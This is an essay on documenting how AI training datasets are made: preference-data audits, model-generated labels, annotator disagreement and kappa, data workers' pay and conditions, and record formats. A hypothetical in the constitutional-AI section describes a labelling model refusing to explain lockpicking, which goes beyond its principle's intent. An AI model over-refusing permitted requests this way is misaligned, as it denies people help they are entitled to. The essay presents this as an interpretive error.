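| Category | Anthropic, chosen | Anthropic, rejected | OpenAI WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
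| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that these datasets favour useful information over social and civic values. But the chosen and rejected answers have almost identical shares in each category, which would be surprising if the categories captured what annotators preferred. The two shares differ by (*w* − *l*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of pairs, *w* is the number in which only the chosen answer falls in a category, and *l* is the number in which only the rejected answer does. For wisdom and knowledge, the shares differ by 0.13 percentage points, a net difference of about 220 pairs out of roughly 169,000.

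So either the wins and losses nearly cancel out, or both versions of a conversation usually get the same category. The second seems more likely, because the categories apply to the whole conversation, including the user's request, which is the same in both versions. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens of each conversation, or roughly 100 words. The two versions are identical up to the final answer, so in a long conversation the classifier may never have reached the part that differed.

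The categories also don't show whether an answer supports or opposes a value. When a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the chosen answer suggested changing the definition of a woman and calling women "Wombo". The researchers counted it under civility and tolerance but noted that it was unethical. The other two datasets reveal even less about preferences because the researchers classified only one answer to each question in them.

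The results are therefore better evidence of what people asked about than of what annotators valued. Obi and colleagues' worry is still reasonable, because a model can't learn much about justice from a few examples. But to study preferences, an auditor would need pairs in which only one answer respects a given value. If annotators chose the answer that protected a third person's privacy in 300 of 400 such pairs, that would be some evidence that they valued privacy, provided the answers they chose weren't also longer or more accurate.

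### When a model does the labelling

The Alpaca GPT-4 answers came from GPT-4, a language model, so no annotator wrote them. Models can also choose between answers. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic described in 2022, a model uses a written principle to compare two answers, and developers use its choices as preference data.

A team can trace such a label to both the people who wrote the principle and the labelling model. For the people, the five steps work as before, and the team can ask them why they chose that wording and what earlier drafts contained. The labelling model also shapes the label, because a written principle always leaves the model something to interpret.

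Suppose a model applies the principle "choose the less harmful answer" to two replies to a user who asks how to pick a lock. One reply explains how and the other refuses. The model chooses the refusal, although the people who wrote the principle had only serious violence in mind. It learned what counts as harmful in training, which may have included earlier human judgements. If Anthropic's published conversations were among them, the team could trace the values back to crowdworkers, whom the company's researchers mostly let decide for themselves what "harmless" meant. Often the team won't be able to trace them that far because the developer doesn't disclose its training data, and the record should then name that developer.

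A team can find out whether the principle or the model applying it has more influence on the labels by changing one at a time. Suppose that, in a dataset of 1,000 labeled pairs of answers, rewording the principle changes 50 labels, while giving the original principle to a different model changes 200. A record that named only the people who wrote the principle would then omit the larger influence. The team should also run the original setup twice, since a model may not always give the same label.

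Model labels have one advantage here because a team can save the exact principle, prompt and model version behind each one. The team can also prompt the model to explain each choice, which might help a reviewer spot a misreading of the principle. But the explanation may not describe how the model reached its choice, and it can't replace a reason from the person who wrote the principle.

### Can a reader infer values from a text?

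Scheuerman and colleagues treat what authors leave out of a publication as another sign of what they value. This can mislead, as ImageNet shows. Its creators didn't disclose how much they paid their annotators, so a coder who read only their papers might conclude that they never thought about it. But in their study of ImageNet, Denton and colleagues found slides from 2010 in which the team did ask whether it was "exploiting chained prisoners". The team's answer, which isn't very satisfying, was to cite statistics suggesting that most workers on Mechanical Turk also had full-time jobs and earned less than 100 dollars a week from the site.

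One choice can also serve several values. Mechanical Turk was cheap and fast, which fits the charge that the team valued efficiency. The team turned down undergraduates because they would have taken too long and cost too much. But it put quality ahead of efficiency when it turned down software that would have reduced the human work, because it wanted people to set the standard. Decisions like these, in which the team had to give up one aim for another, are better evidence of its values than a choice that suited every aim.

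Coders also bring their own values. Scheuerman and colleagues disclose that all three worked at Google and that their backgrounds include computer science, sociology and gender studies. They accept that computer-vision researchers might describe the same values differently, and they consider their openness about this a strength. This openness helps readers but doesn't settle whose description is right. Someone who builds benchmarks might see a fair way to compare models where Scheuerman and colleagues see universality at the expense of context. The researchers also chose not to formally measure agreement between coders, because the coding required interpretation.

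When all five researchers coded the same 200 conversations, Obi and colleagues measured their agreement at 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This shows that people who have discussed the seven categories at length can apply them consistently, but not that the categories are the right ones. Obi and colleagues say they focused mainly on Western values. They also put a question about where to get a flu vaccination under information seeking, whereas a nurse might well have put it under well-being.

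A team documenting its own dataset can ask the people who made a choice why they made it, which a historian often can't do. Suppose the team infers that the client for the face dataset picked five ethnicities because they were easy to sell, and the client replies that its largest customer had to report on those five groups. The team can then print the reply beside its own interpretation and ask to see the reporting rule.

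## What should the record say about annotators and their disagreements?

People who label data often disagree, but most datasets give each item only one label. Somebody has to decide which judgement to keep, usually by majority vote. This discards the other judgements, along with most of the clues to why people disagreed.

### What a majority vote removes

Suppose five annotators label the same 100 posts as hateful or harmless. Three annotators belong to group A and two to group B. Some of the posts attack group B with an insult that outsiders don't recognise.

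| Posts | Group A (3 annotators) | Group B (2 annotators) | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| 30 | Harmless | Hateful | Harmless |
| 50 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |

The published dataset labels 20 posts as hateful. It does not record that both annotators from the community under attack objected to 30 others, and a model trained on it will learn that the insult is harmless. If the labelling firm had happened to hire three people from group B and two from group A, the same rule would have labelled 50 posts as hateful.

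A majority vote can also hide poor working conditions. Suppose all five annotators hold the same view but have so little time that each mislabels a fifth of the posts at random. The majority label will be wrong on only about 6 per cent of the posts. A requester who spot-checks the final labels will find few errors and have no reason to ask how fast the annotators had to work.

Requesters can also remove disagreement before the vote by rejecting answers and refusing to pay for them. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2015 survey in which 94 per cent of crowdworkers reported having work rejected or going unpaid, often because the instructions were unclear.

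### Agreement beyond luck

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label. In the example, an annotator from group A and one from group B agree on 70 of the 100 posts. But some of that agreement could be luck. Group A calls 20 per cent of the posts hateful and group B 50 per cent. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would both choose "hateful" for 10 per cent of posts (0.2 × 0.5) and "harmless" for 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), so they would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators get beyond luck:

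kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Within each group, kappa is 1. A single average for all five annotators would conceal that pattern.

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be very low even when people agree most of the time. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) describes XTREMESPEECH, a dataset of 20,297 social media passages from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya, collected and labelled by 13 fact-checkers. The fact-checkers classified each passage as derogatory, exclusionary (roughly, inciting discrimination) or dangerous (roughly, inciting violence), then checked some of one another's work. In Brazil they agreed on 85.9 per cent of the passages they cross-checked, yet kappa was 0.08. About 93 per cent of the Brazilian passages are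 labelled derogatory, so fact-checkers would often agree by chance. The agreement rate and kappa together imply that random labelling would have produced about 85 per cent agreement.

Some versions of kappa estimate chance agreement differently. "Free-marginal" kappa assumes that every label is equally likely, so with three labels it puts chance agreement at one third. By that measure, the same Brazilian labels would score 0.79. A record should therefore name the statistic it uses and give the raw agreement and the share of each label beside it.

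### Why was agreement in Kenya so low?

XTREMESPEECH's data statement omits the kappa of 0.13 for the Kenyan passages, though it appears in another appendix of the same paper. Two fact-checkers, both men, labelled these passages, and each relabelled 1,250 of the other's. They agreed on 58.1 per cent, compared with about 52 per cent expected by chance.

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* treats this low agreement as "evidence about taxonomies, not about annotators". If trained local people can't agree on whether a passage is derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, the simplest explanation is that the categories don't match a distinction their community makes. The audit also reports that agreement was highest where the language community had designed the categories. For example, kappa was 0.75 for the Hausa part of AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in African languages.

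Their disagreements fit that explanation fairly well. The two men agreed on 69 per cent of the derogatory passages and 57 per cent of the dangerous ones, but only 12 per cent of the exclusionary ones, which suggests they had particular trouble with this middle category.

But there are other explanations. XTREMESPEECH contains no neutral posts, so its annotators had only hard distinctions to make. They had also helped to design the scheme, so it was not simply imposed on them. The comparison with AfriHate exaggerates the gap, because AfriHate's 0.75 is a free-marginal kappa, and the Kenyan labels would score 0.37 on that measure. Most importantly, the person checking a passage saw only its text, but the definition of "dangerous" requires the speaker to have great influence over the audience. The checker often couldn't know that from the text, so some of the disagreement may come from missing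 information.

The Kenyan fact-checkers did find the cause of another disagreement, about whom the passages targeted. One of them labelled the Kikuyu and Kalenjin as ethnic minorities because political disputes often set them against everyone else. The other objected that they were among the country's largest groups and held power. After several discussions, the team added the label "large ethnic groups", a solution they would not have found from kappa alone. It became the most common target in the Kenyan data.

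Most datasets come with even less information. Only six of the 25 "slices" in the audit, each covering one language in one resource, had their own agreement figure. At least one team had a good reason to leave it out, since measuring agreement means showing abusive posts to more people. The audit accepts this reason but recommends a sentence that states it and explains how the team checked the labels instead.

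### Telling values from unclear instructions

Low agreement could mean that annotators have different values, read the instructions differently, or were rushing. Each cause would lead to different findings if the team investigated further.

| Check | Different values | Unclear instructions | Rushed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person labels the item again | Mostly the same answer | Answer may change | Answer often changes |
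| Compare agreement within and between groups | Higher within groups, if the values follow group lines | Usually similar | Usually similar |
| Clarify the rule | Gap mostly remains | Gap shrinks | Little change |
| Allow more time | Little change | Little change | Gap shrinks |

To make these comparisons possible, the record has to keep each annotator's labels as well as the final label, and identify each annotator by the same code across all items. It also needs to include the exact instructions, what annotators could see besides the text, how long they had, what they earned, and a sample of their reasons for choosing their labels. Two annotators are too few to compare groups, because with only one person from each group, a difference between the groups can't be distinguished from a difference between the two individuals.

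The checks can still mislead. Annotators in one group may agree because they all used the same translated guide, as some Venezuelan workers did. And if a gap closes when the requester clarifies a rule, the annotators may be following the rule without agreeing with it. A team could ask annotators what the rule requires for a small sample of posts and what they personally think of those posts. If their answers match only on the first question, the instructions are clear but the annotators' own views differ.

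### Twenty-five questions for the requester

CrowdWorkSheets, the form Díaz and colleagues proposed, collects much of this information. Its 25 questions cover the task, the choice of annotators, the platform, the analysis of the labels and what happens after release. Requesters give the exact instructions and say how they tested them. They also state which perspectives they sought or screened out, how much they paid, whether they looked for patterns in annotators' disagreements, and how they turned individual answers into final labels.

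Díaz and colleagues fill in the form for an imaginary dataset of 20,000 tweets. The requester recruits people who have experienced online harassment and pays them $6.25 per batch of 40 tweets. Each batch is designed to take at most 15 minutes, so the intended pay is at least $25 an hour. Overall agreement is low, with a kappa of only 0.25, but members of many demographic groups agree closely with one another and differ from the majority. The requester therefore publishes every response and lets users of the dataset decide how to combine them.

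Even this careful requester screened annotators in a way that a reader might question. It picked several tweets that the research team considered unambiguously toxic and turned away anyone who didn't label them that way. This may keep out people who enjoy abuse, but it also means that annotators had to agree with the team about those tweets to take part. Because the form has a question about screening, a reader at least learns of this.

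The form's main weakness is that the requester answers every question, including whether the annotators' backgrounds affected their labels. An annotator who found the instructions confusing has no way to say so unless the requester invites comments and reports them.

### Does background predict labels?

Annotators' backgrounds sometimes affect how they label data. Díaz and colleagues cite a study of tweets by young people involved in gangs in Chicago, in which local people with ties to the community labelled the tweets differently from graduate students in social work, who had trained for the task but didn't know the neighbourhood. *Label from Somewhere* cites further studies that link annotators' experiences, social positions and beliefs to their labels for political stance, sentiment and toxic language.

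Familiarity with a subject doesn't always help annotators. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty found that medical experts were more likely than other people to mark a relation, such as a drug treating a disease, as stated in a sentence when it wasn't, because they already knew it to be true.

These accounts give the direction of the differences but not their size, so a requester can't use them to estimate how much a different pool of annotators would change a particular dataset. The requester can estimate that from its own labels. In the example with two groups, group B called 50 per cent of posts hateful, 30 percentage points more than group A's 20 per cent. The record should also show how much people differ within each group. If individual rates in group B ran from 15 to 85 per cent, a requester could predict little about how someone labels from the fact that they belong to it.

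### Asking annotators how they reached a judgement

Demographic fields leave a reader to guess which part of a person's background mattered. *Label from Somewhere* tests a method called reflexive annotating, in which annotators say so themselves at the moment of judgement. The researchers recruited 30 crowdworkers through the platform Prolific and interviewed five of them afterwards. The task had three steps:

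1. Participants gave their ethnicity, gender and ability.
2. They noted how each of these had helped or hindered them in areas such as work and education.
3. They rated the fairness of two texts, a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for beauty products. They then highlighted passages that had influenced them, attached parts of their identity to each passage, and briefly explained the connection.

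The relevant part of a person's identity changed from text to text. In the job advertisement, one Black woman linked her gender to a reference to a male-dominated executive team. In the beauty advertisement, she linked her ethnicity to a passage that she thought treated darker skin as inferior. A demographic form would have recorded her gender and ethnicity for both ratings, but not which one was relevant to each.

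Some explanations had little to do with the annotator's own group. One man said he had never experienced discrimination in hiring but could easily imagine how it would feel. Another participant's explanation was more informative than their rating, because they first rated the job advertisement "very fair" and then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people.

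The identity labels people chose for themselves weren't always reliable. One woman criticised the beauty advertisement mainly for excluding people on low incomes, but the only label she attached was gender. A program that sorted explanations by label would have missed her point about income.

The exercise was also hard on some people. One man said that remembering how he had tried to fit in as a child could be emotional. A white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another was uncomfortable sharing intimate information until she was reassured that Prolific would not pass it on. A few participants wrote almost nothing, and one explanation was just the word "Women". The researchers interpret such answers as people choosing to hold back, which is plausible, although some may have been in a hurry or misunderstood the task.

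The study shows that people can give such explanations, but not that the prompts improve the labels, because no comparison group did the task without the prompts. The researchers also wrote the texts to contain obvious cues about fairness, and asked participants how, rather than whether, their identity had shaped their perception. Someone who disliked the job advertisement because it was badly written might still have looked for a way to attribute that reaction to their identity.

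Cost limits how widely a team could use the method. Participants were paid £9 an hour and spent 32 minutes on average, so two ratings cost about £4.80. At that rate, three labels for each of 20,000 posts would cost £144,000. The real figure would be lower, since each person needs the introduction only once, but still far too high for most projects. Using the prompts only on 200 posts that had caused disagreement, with three labels each, would cost at most £1,440. The researchers also suggest reserving the method for difficult or high-stakes cases.

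### When contributors help to shape the task

All 30 participants worked alone on a task that somebody else had designed. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) instead held workshops where journalists and activists annotated news about gender-related violence together, in several languages. Participants continued annotating between meetings. The researchers wanted to explore whether AI tools could help journalists report such violence responsibly, and participants could also question whether AI should have any role in that work.

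People who discuss their annotations still need a common scheme. Gao and colleagues found that including many perspectives also meant limiting how much context they considered. They describe working towards a "tactical consensus", which seems to mean enough agreement to proceed with the task. The record should include the views people set aside to reach that consensus, or it will look as though everyone agreed from the start. The researchers also struggled with how to pay people for their labour without turning the relationship into a transaction.

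World Wide Dishes went further in letting contributors change what the dataset contained. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers supplied information about 765 dishes associated with 106 countries. "Community ambassadors" recruited people they knew and passed their comments to the organisers. Contributors suggested fields that the organisers hadn't considered, such as the utensils people use and the time of day they eat a dish. The organisers shortened the consent form after ambassadors warned that people could read it but not understand it. Contributors also got the WhatsApp groups they asked for.

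The organisers also decided not to enforce one correct account of each dish, so two countries could claim the same dish and people could list different ingredients for it. That works well for a collection of recipes and customs. It's harder for a hate-speech dataset if software using it must remove a post or leave it up, although the dataset can still keep every judgement and let developers choose how to combine them.

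The evidence about World Wide Dishes comes mainly from nine organisers reflecting on their own project, and readers learn contributors' views mostly through them. Contributors were unpaid because the project had no money to pay them, and some ambassadors hesitated to ask friends and relatives to work for free. A record that celebrated participation without mentioning this would be misleading.

### Privacy, and one person's view of a group

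The more details a record includes about each annotator, the easier it is to identify them. Suppose a dataset has 40 annotators and lists each one's age band, gender and region. Four age bands, three genders and five regions make 60 combinations, so many annotators would be the only person with their combination. A colleague could then look up how they had labelled every post. The Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH had two annotators, so almost any personal detail attached to the labels could identify someone.

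Complete anonymity also has a drawback, because annotators can't withdraw their labels later. The requester in Díaz and colleagues' imaginary project groups demographic details so that no combination identifies anyone, keeps no link between people and their answers, and warns annotators in advance that they won't be able to withdraw. Hall and colleagues published the information about dishes and stored the contributors' personal details separately. A labelling project could do something similar by publishing labels under codes and giving the key to someone outside the labelling firm, who could delete a person's labels on request. Even then, a distinctive way of labelling or a personal story in an explanation might identify someone, so a team may have to publish only summaries of the explanations.

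Annotators should also be free to leave personal questions blank without losing pay. The record can report how many did so. If the annotators who leave questions blank are mostly from the groups that a dataset concerns, the demographic totals will undercount those groups.

Details about annotators can also make a few people seem to represent millions. On World Wide Dishes' leaderboard, all 33 dishes from the Philippines came from one contributor. Nigeria had 22 contributors, but an ambassador still noticed that the Hausa, one of the country's three major ethnic groups, were underrepresented. In *Label from Somewhere*, two women reacted too differently to the beauty advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness" for either reaction to count as "the female view". One liked the phrase because she was unhappy with her skin, while the other took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough.

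XTREMESPEECH has a similar problem. Maronikolakis and colleagues present it as a dataset that directly involves affected communities, but the annotators were fact-checkers who knew those communities through their work. They were probably much better placed to label the passages than anonymous crowdworkers abroad, but no woman labelled any of the 396 Kenyan passages that targeted women. The record should describe the Kenyan annotators as "two male Kenyan fact-checkers" rather than "the Kenyan community".

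## What belongs in a reflexive record, and who should write it?

Díaz and colleagues wrote their form for dataset developers, as did most others who have proposed a format. Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Documenting Data Production Processes*, instead asked data workers what they would want a record to contain. The study ran from May 2019 to November 2021 at the Buenos Aires and Sofia firms. It combined 33 interviews with five online workshops, in which workers, managers and some clients redesigned the firms' documentation with the researchers. The study was an attempt by several of the researchers to try out the reflexive documentation they had proposed, but not tested, in 2021. Nineteen of the interviews date from 2019, when they first visited the two firms, so the study partly returns to people they already knew.

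### From a scoreboard to a wiki

In 2019 the Buenos Aires firm mainly documented its workers' mistakes. Noah, a data worker, described three measures of individual performance and a planned fourth. They mostly counted errors and work the requester had sent back. The quality department combined the figures into a "scoreboard" that the whole company could see. The firm wasn't unusual in tracking its workers closely, since *Making Data Work Count* found constant monitoring at both of the Indian centres it covered.

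The firm recruits in very poor neighbourhoods and presents professional growth as part of its mission. The researchers told its managers that the scoreboard contradicted that mission, and suggested recording each project's background and purpose instead. The co-founder agreed. By September 2020 the firm had put Nati, a former quality analyst, in charge of redesigning its documentation. She asked colleagues what they needed, dropped old practices and introduced a wiki for each project that described its processes, tools and best practices. New workers could learn from the wikis, which mattered because people left often. Some clients also read and corrected the wikis and shared them within their own companies.

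But the wikis took a lot of work, and the firm did most of it. Pablo, a team leader, said it had gone "from not documenting at all to documenting everything". The main client, a large e-commerce company that ordered 90 per cent of the firm's projects, kept asking for new documents. Sole, who led another team, no longer knew whom she was writing for. She might want to document many things, but she had to ask what the client was interested in. Nobody seems to have planned this shift towards the client's interests, but it is hard to see how the firm could have avoided it when one client provided nearly all of its work.

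The wikis were supposed to help workers, but workers were getting little from them. At the workshops in October 2021, some workers didn't know they could read about other projects. Others lacked access because clients wanted details kept confidential, and managers had left many entries vague for the same reason. Workers asked the managers to trust them with complete versions, but the managers answered that clients often didn't allow it. Restricted access also made the wikis harder to keep accurate, since workers couldn't correct pages they couldn't read.

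The workers suggested an edit history, a glossary, and more pictures and videos. A team leader doubted that automation would help much, because so much knowledge passed between people in daily conversation. He thought a spreadsheet, an email or a chat could be enough of a record. Keeping these would also save work, because an email in which a client changes a category already has a date, a sender and often a reason.

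### Three forms that most annotators couldn't read

The Sofia firm had no standard documentation in 2019. After the researchers reported back, it started a machine-learning course for its workers and built a database of past projects, which the workers couldn't open. Meanwhile, it moved labelling abroad, and by November 2021 annotators in Syria were doing 90 per cent of its projects. A partner organisation there recruited them, which put two intermediaries between a client and an annotator.

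In early 2021 the managers began drafting three forms. "Scope of Work", completed before work starts, sets out what the client has ordered. "Dataset Documentation" gives the client information it can publish. "Post Mortem" covers problems that came up during the work. Eva, who was piloting one of the forms, said written terms would keep clients from adding requirements later. This is useful protection for a small supplier, and it may also benefit annotators if it spares them extra work for the same money.

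But the managers designed all three forms for themselves and their clients, and wrote them in English, which most of the Syrian annotators couldn't read. The partner organisation's managers translated the task instructions into Arabic and used them in training. According to the workshop notes, the annotators received only these instructions and took part in documentation only if asked.

### Filming a harbour

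The Sofia workshops centred on a real annotation order. Three researchers at a Nordic university wanted to train a safety system to raise an alarm if, for example, someone fell into the water at a harbour. They had thermal video from security cameras, and the annotators in Syria labelled the people and vehicles in it.

The participants drew a stakeholder map of the order, and someone described the workflow as "shaped like a pyramid". A professor and two doctoral students at the university were at the top, with an outside partner that was paying for part of the project and would use the system. The Sofia firm's managers and quality analyst came next, followed by a supervisor in Syria who picked the team, and then the annotators.

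Some notes on the map are more revealing than the job titles. According to one, nobody was labelling animals because the requester didn't need them. According to another, poor image quality can double the work. When that happened, the managers could ask the client for more money or fewer videos, and the client would agree "if clients are kind". The map covers the organisations involved in the order but not the people the cameras filmed.

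In the role-play that followed, each group took on another group's role and wrote down what someone in that role would need to know. The requesters, playing annotators, wrote many questions about categories, difficult cases, the desired output and how precise the labels had to be. The real annotators then said they would also want to know two things the requesters hadn't thought of: how much they would earn, and whether the data could harm the people in it, or harm the annotators themselves if it was violent or offensive.

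The annotators also saw the question about precision differently, because it affects their pay. Suppose an annotator earns 6 euros for a video that takes an hour to label with loose outlines. If the requester wants tight outlines and the work takes 90 minutes, the annotator's pay falls from 6 euros an hour to 4. Requesters and managers usually decided how precise the outlines had to be without asking annotators.

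Three academics in one session are too few to show how often requesters overlook such things. But Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Locating Risk*, when they interviewed 23 people who design crowdwork tasks with sensitive content. These designers mostly guessed how much distress workers could tolerate. One assumed that anyone who uses the internet has seen it all before. Another had stopped collecting feedback because they expected workers to exaggerate their complaints. A third designer learned from feedback that a task had given someone symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

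### Ten questions from data workers

Only the annotators attended the last session of the Sofia workshops. The researchers had planned to discuss documentation, but the annotators mostly wanted to talk about earning a living. Managers divided the client's payment equally among the team, regardless of how much each person had done. The annotators had no say in the team's size, so managers could reduce each person's share by adding people. The annotators also had to log their work in a shared spreadsheet that any of them could alter. They wanted the documentation to include what a project paid but keep each person's earnings private.

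From the workshops at both firms, Miceli and colleagues drew five design considerations, each with two questions that workers wanted answered.

| Documentation should | Questions from data workers |
|---|---|
| Be collaborative | Who is the requester? Who else is working on this project? |
| Enable communication, including from workers to clients | What kind of data is this, and where does it come from? What have we learned from this project? |
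| Continue throughout the project | How has the project changed over time? What will the client use the data for? |
| Fit into existing routines | What should we do with the data? Which tools do we use? |
| Adapt to the needs of different people | How difficult is the task? How much does it pay each worker? |

A datasheet covers some of this, such as where the data come from and what they are for. But it mainly serves people deciding whether to use a finished dataset. An annotator needs to know about pay and difficulty before agreeing to do the work, so part of the record has to be written before labeling begins.

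The two groups had somewhat different priorities. Annotators working for the Sofia firm cared most about pay, while workers in Buenos Aires cared more about what each client expected. Miceli and colleagues attributed this to the workers' contracts. The Buenos Aires workers had a fixed salary and regular performance reviews, so knowing a client's standards could improve their ratings.

Another possible reason is that their managers were listening. Four managers and 13 workers attended the Buenos Aires workshops. The researchers proposed an additional workers-only session, but the firm declined, citing scheduling problems. It also repeatedly declined to invite a client. These workers earned the legal minimum, about 1.50 US dollars an hour in 2019, which left them below the poverty line, so they probably had concerns about pay too. In the Sofia workshops, annotators did raise pay in front of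 managers and clients, but pay became the main topic only after the managers and clients had left.

Managers also influenced which workers the researchers met. In Buenos Aires, the number and choice of participants were part of a negotiation that lasted months. The ten questions are therefore good evidence of what some workers want to know, but workers may also care about topics that aren't on the list. The changes at the two firms partly followed the researchers' own advice, so they don't show what a labelling firm would do unprompted.

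### One document for several groups

Miceli and colleagues recommend treating documentation as a boundary object, an idea they take from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer. A boundary object is something that several groups use for different purposes while it stays recognisably the same thing. For example, a botanist can use a city map to find gardens and an official can use it to find district borders, without either having to understand the other's work. In *Data Cards* (2022), Pushkarna and colleagues had already described their format as a boundary object, mainly for readers such as product managers and policy staff. Miceli and colleagues also include the people who produce the data.

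An annotator on the harbour videos might use the record to check how to label a cyclist half hidden behind a van. A manager might look up the agreed price, and the requester might want to know whether a rule had changed halfway through. All three could use the same dated instructions, although the annotator would need them in Arabic.

A document meant for everyone may end up serving whoever has the most power over it, as the wikis in Buenos Aires did. Miceli and colleagues accept that power shapes boundary objects, which is one reason they would rather keep conflicting views side by side than have the parties agree on a single account. When unequal groups look for a consensus, the stronger group's view is likely to prevail, and the record then makes it look like everyone's.

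Gao and colleagues came to a different conclusion because they needed a label scheme that people could apply. Their project on news about gender-related violence involved 79 people from 35 countries, who couldn't agree on whether an article should give the exact location of a crime. After the first workshop, the researchers held separate workshops in Spanish and English. The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, reached a working agreement. Agreement was harder for the English speakers, who came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya.

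 The two approaches are compatible, since a team can choose one rule for the labels and still record the one it turned down.

### Six fields

The study produced design ideas but no finished form. One way to turn them into a form is to give every contested decision the same six fields.

| Field | What to write | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the team chose, when, who decided and whom they consulted | Requester |
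| Rejected alternatives | The other options and the reasons against them | Requester, and whoever proposed them |
| Pay and terms | What the requester paid, what annotators received, unpaid time, warnings and the right to stop | Labelling firm and annotators |
| Dissent | Who objected, by role, why, and what happened next | Annotators and people in the data |
| Change history | Each version, with its date, author and reason | Project managers |
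| Withheld | What kind of information is missing, who asked for that and why | Whoever asked |

Rejected alternatives need their own field because authors rarely volunteer them. Balayn, Kulynych and Gürses (2021), in *Exploring Data Pipelines through the Process Lens*, reviewed 67 publications about computer-vision datasets and how people build them. Fewer than a tenth discussed certain properties of the labels, and only two datasets came with any reasoning about whether the set of labels was complete. The publications also rarely reported how teams processed their images. Cropping a photograph after it has been labelled may remove what the label refers to, so the change history should include the order of the steps.

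Existing records vary widely in what they disclose about pay. *BEDD* (2023), a dataset for training and testing software agents in the video game Minecraft, reports paying 20 contractors 20 dollars an hour and 65 crowdworkers about 15. *SAFARI* (2026), a collection of stereotypes from sub-Saharan Africa, reports only that participants' pay was above the local minimum wage, although participants saw the amount in advance. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) is more informative. Its four annotators, hired through a staffing agency, worked about 20 hours a week for eight weeks at 15 dollars an hour, so a reader can work out that each earned about 2,400 dollars and that the job then ended. The annotators also helped refine the definitions, and a change history could show which definitions they helped refine.

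An hourly rate can still mislead if the record leaves out the terms. One designer told Qian and colleagues that workers could leave a distressing task at any time without it counting against them, but those who left early lost their pay. The record should mention both the freedom to leave and the loss of pay.

Some dissent is easy to collect during the work. Annotators for *SAM 3* (2025), a model that outlines objects in images and videos, could reject a phrase as too vague. This works for single items, but someone who thinks a whole category is wrong needs another way to say so. The record should describe how people could object, because a lack of objections means little if nobody could object safely.

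The field for withheld information would have helped in Buenos Aires, where a reader couldn't tell whether an entry was vague because the client wanted secrecy or because nobody knew the answer. The field could hold a single line, such as "Client's name withheld at the client's request", which reveals very little.

The six fields would probably work better next to the decisions they concern than in a separate section on power at the end of a datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* initially had a separate section on legal and ethical matters, but product teams tended to avoid it, so those questions were moved to the relevant stages of the work.

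### The same decision in two styles

In the invented hate-speech project, the university group changed its rule about insults to migrants. An ordinary datasheet entry might read:

> Annotators at a labelling firm labelled 20,000 social media posts as hateful or harmless. Three annotators labelled each post, and the final label is the one most of them chose. Insults to migrants count as hateful if they mention where the person comes from. The university group paid the firm 12 cents a label.

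A reflexive entry for the change of rule might read:

> - Decision: Insults to migrants count as hateful only if they mention where the person comes from. The university group decided this on 20 March, after asking the labelling firm and the annotators for comments.
> - Rejected alternative: Version 1 of the instructions counted every insult to migrants as hateful. The group expected software trained on those labels to remove too many posts.
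> - Pay and terms: The group paid the firm 12 cents a label, and the firm paid annotators 6 cents. An annotator labelling 60 posts an hour would earn 3.60 dollars an hour. Nobody paid the annotators for the time they spent commenting on the instructions.
> - Dissent: Four of the 12 annotators objected that the new rule misses insults about accents and religion. The group kept the rule and published 500 test posts with the labels from both versions.
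> - Change history: Version 2 replaced version 1 before the main labelling began. In the test, 40 of the 500 labels differed between the two versions. When annotators applied version 1 twice, 15 labels differed.
> - Withheld: The record omits the foundation's comments on this rule at the foundation's request, and the firm's name at the firm's request.

Both entries are accurate, and the short one is enough for someone who only wants to know what the labels mean. But it leaves out that the group considered a broader rule, and that the choice probably affected about 5 per cent of the labels, or around 1,000 of the 20,000 posts if the test posts are typical. A developer who prefers the broader rule could search for posts about migrants and have them relabelled.

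The last field also corrects the power map, which marked the foundation as absent from both the categories and the instructions. The reader learns that the foundation commented, though not what it wrote, and can ask about it. But the foundation also has to approve the release, so it could insist on removing that line. The firm and the annotators should keep their own dated copies of the record so that they, at least, would notice the removal.

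The reflexive entry is much longer, and no team could write one for every decision. A sensible rule is to write one when somebody objected to the decision or when a test shows that another choice would have changed many labels.

### Dividing up the writing

In their 2020 study of annotation, Miceli and colleagues argued that labelling firms and clients should share the work of documentation with annotators, and the wikis in Buenos Aires show why. In a fair division, each party would write about what it knows best, and the requester would combine the parts and pay for everyone's time. The requester could reply to an objection but not edit it.

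Annotators should be able to write in their own language and check the translation. The workers in the 2022 study wanted to enter information through simple checklists or multiple-choice questions, but preferred pictures and videos alongside the information they read. Checklists are quick and easy to translate, but they suit facts such as pay better than objections, which need free text.

A requester can't always reach the annotators directly. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* used comments from internal annotators to improve the tutorials for external ones, who were having the same problems. This is a good way to find unclear instructions, but an employee can't speak for a contractor about pay or job security. The record should show whose comments the requester received.

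Workers represented by an organisation can write far more than a comment. Pidoux and colleagues describe how the African union and the non-governmental organisation that mapped the continent's labelling firms also wrote the project's data management plan and consent form together. Most annotators on a commercial order have no such organisation and may need someone outside the firm to collect their objections and remove their names.

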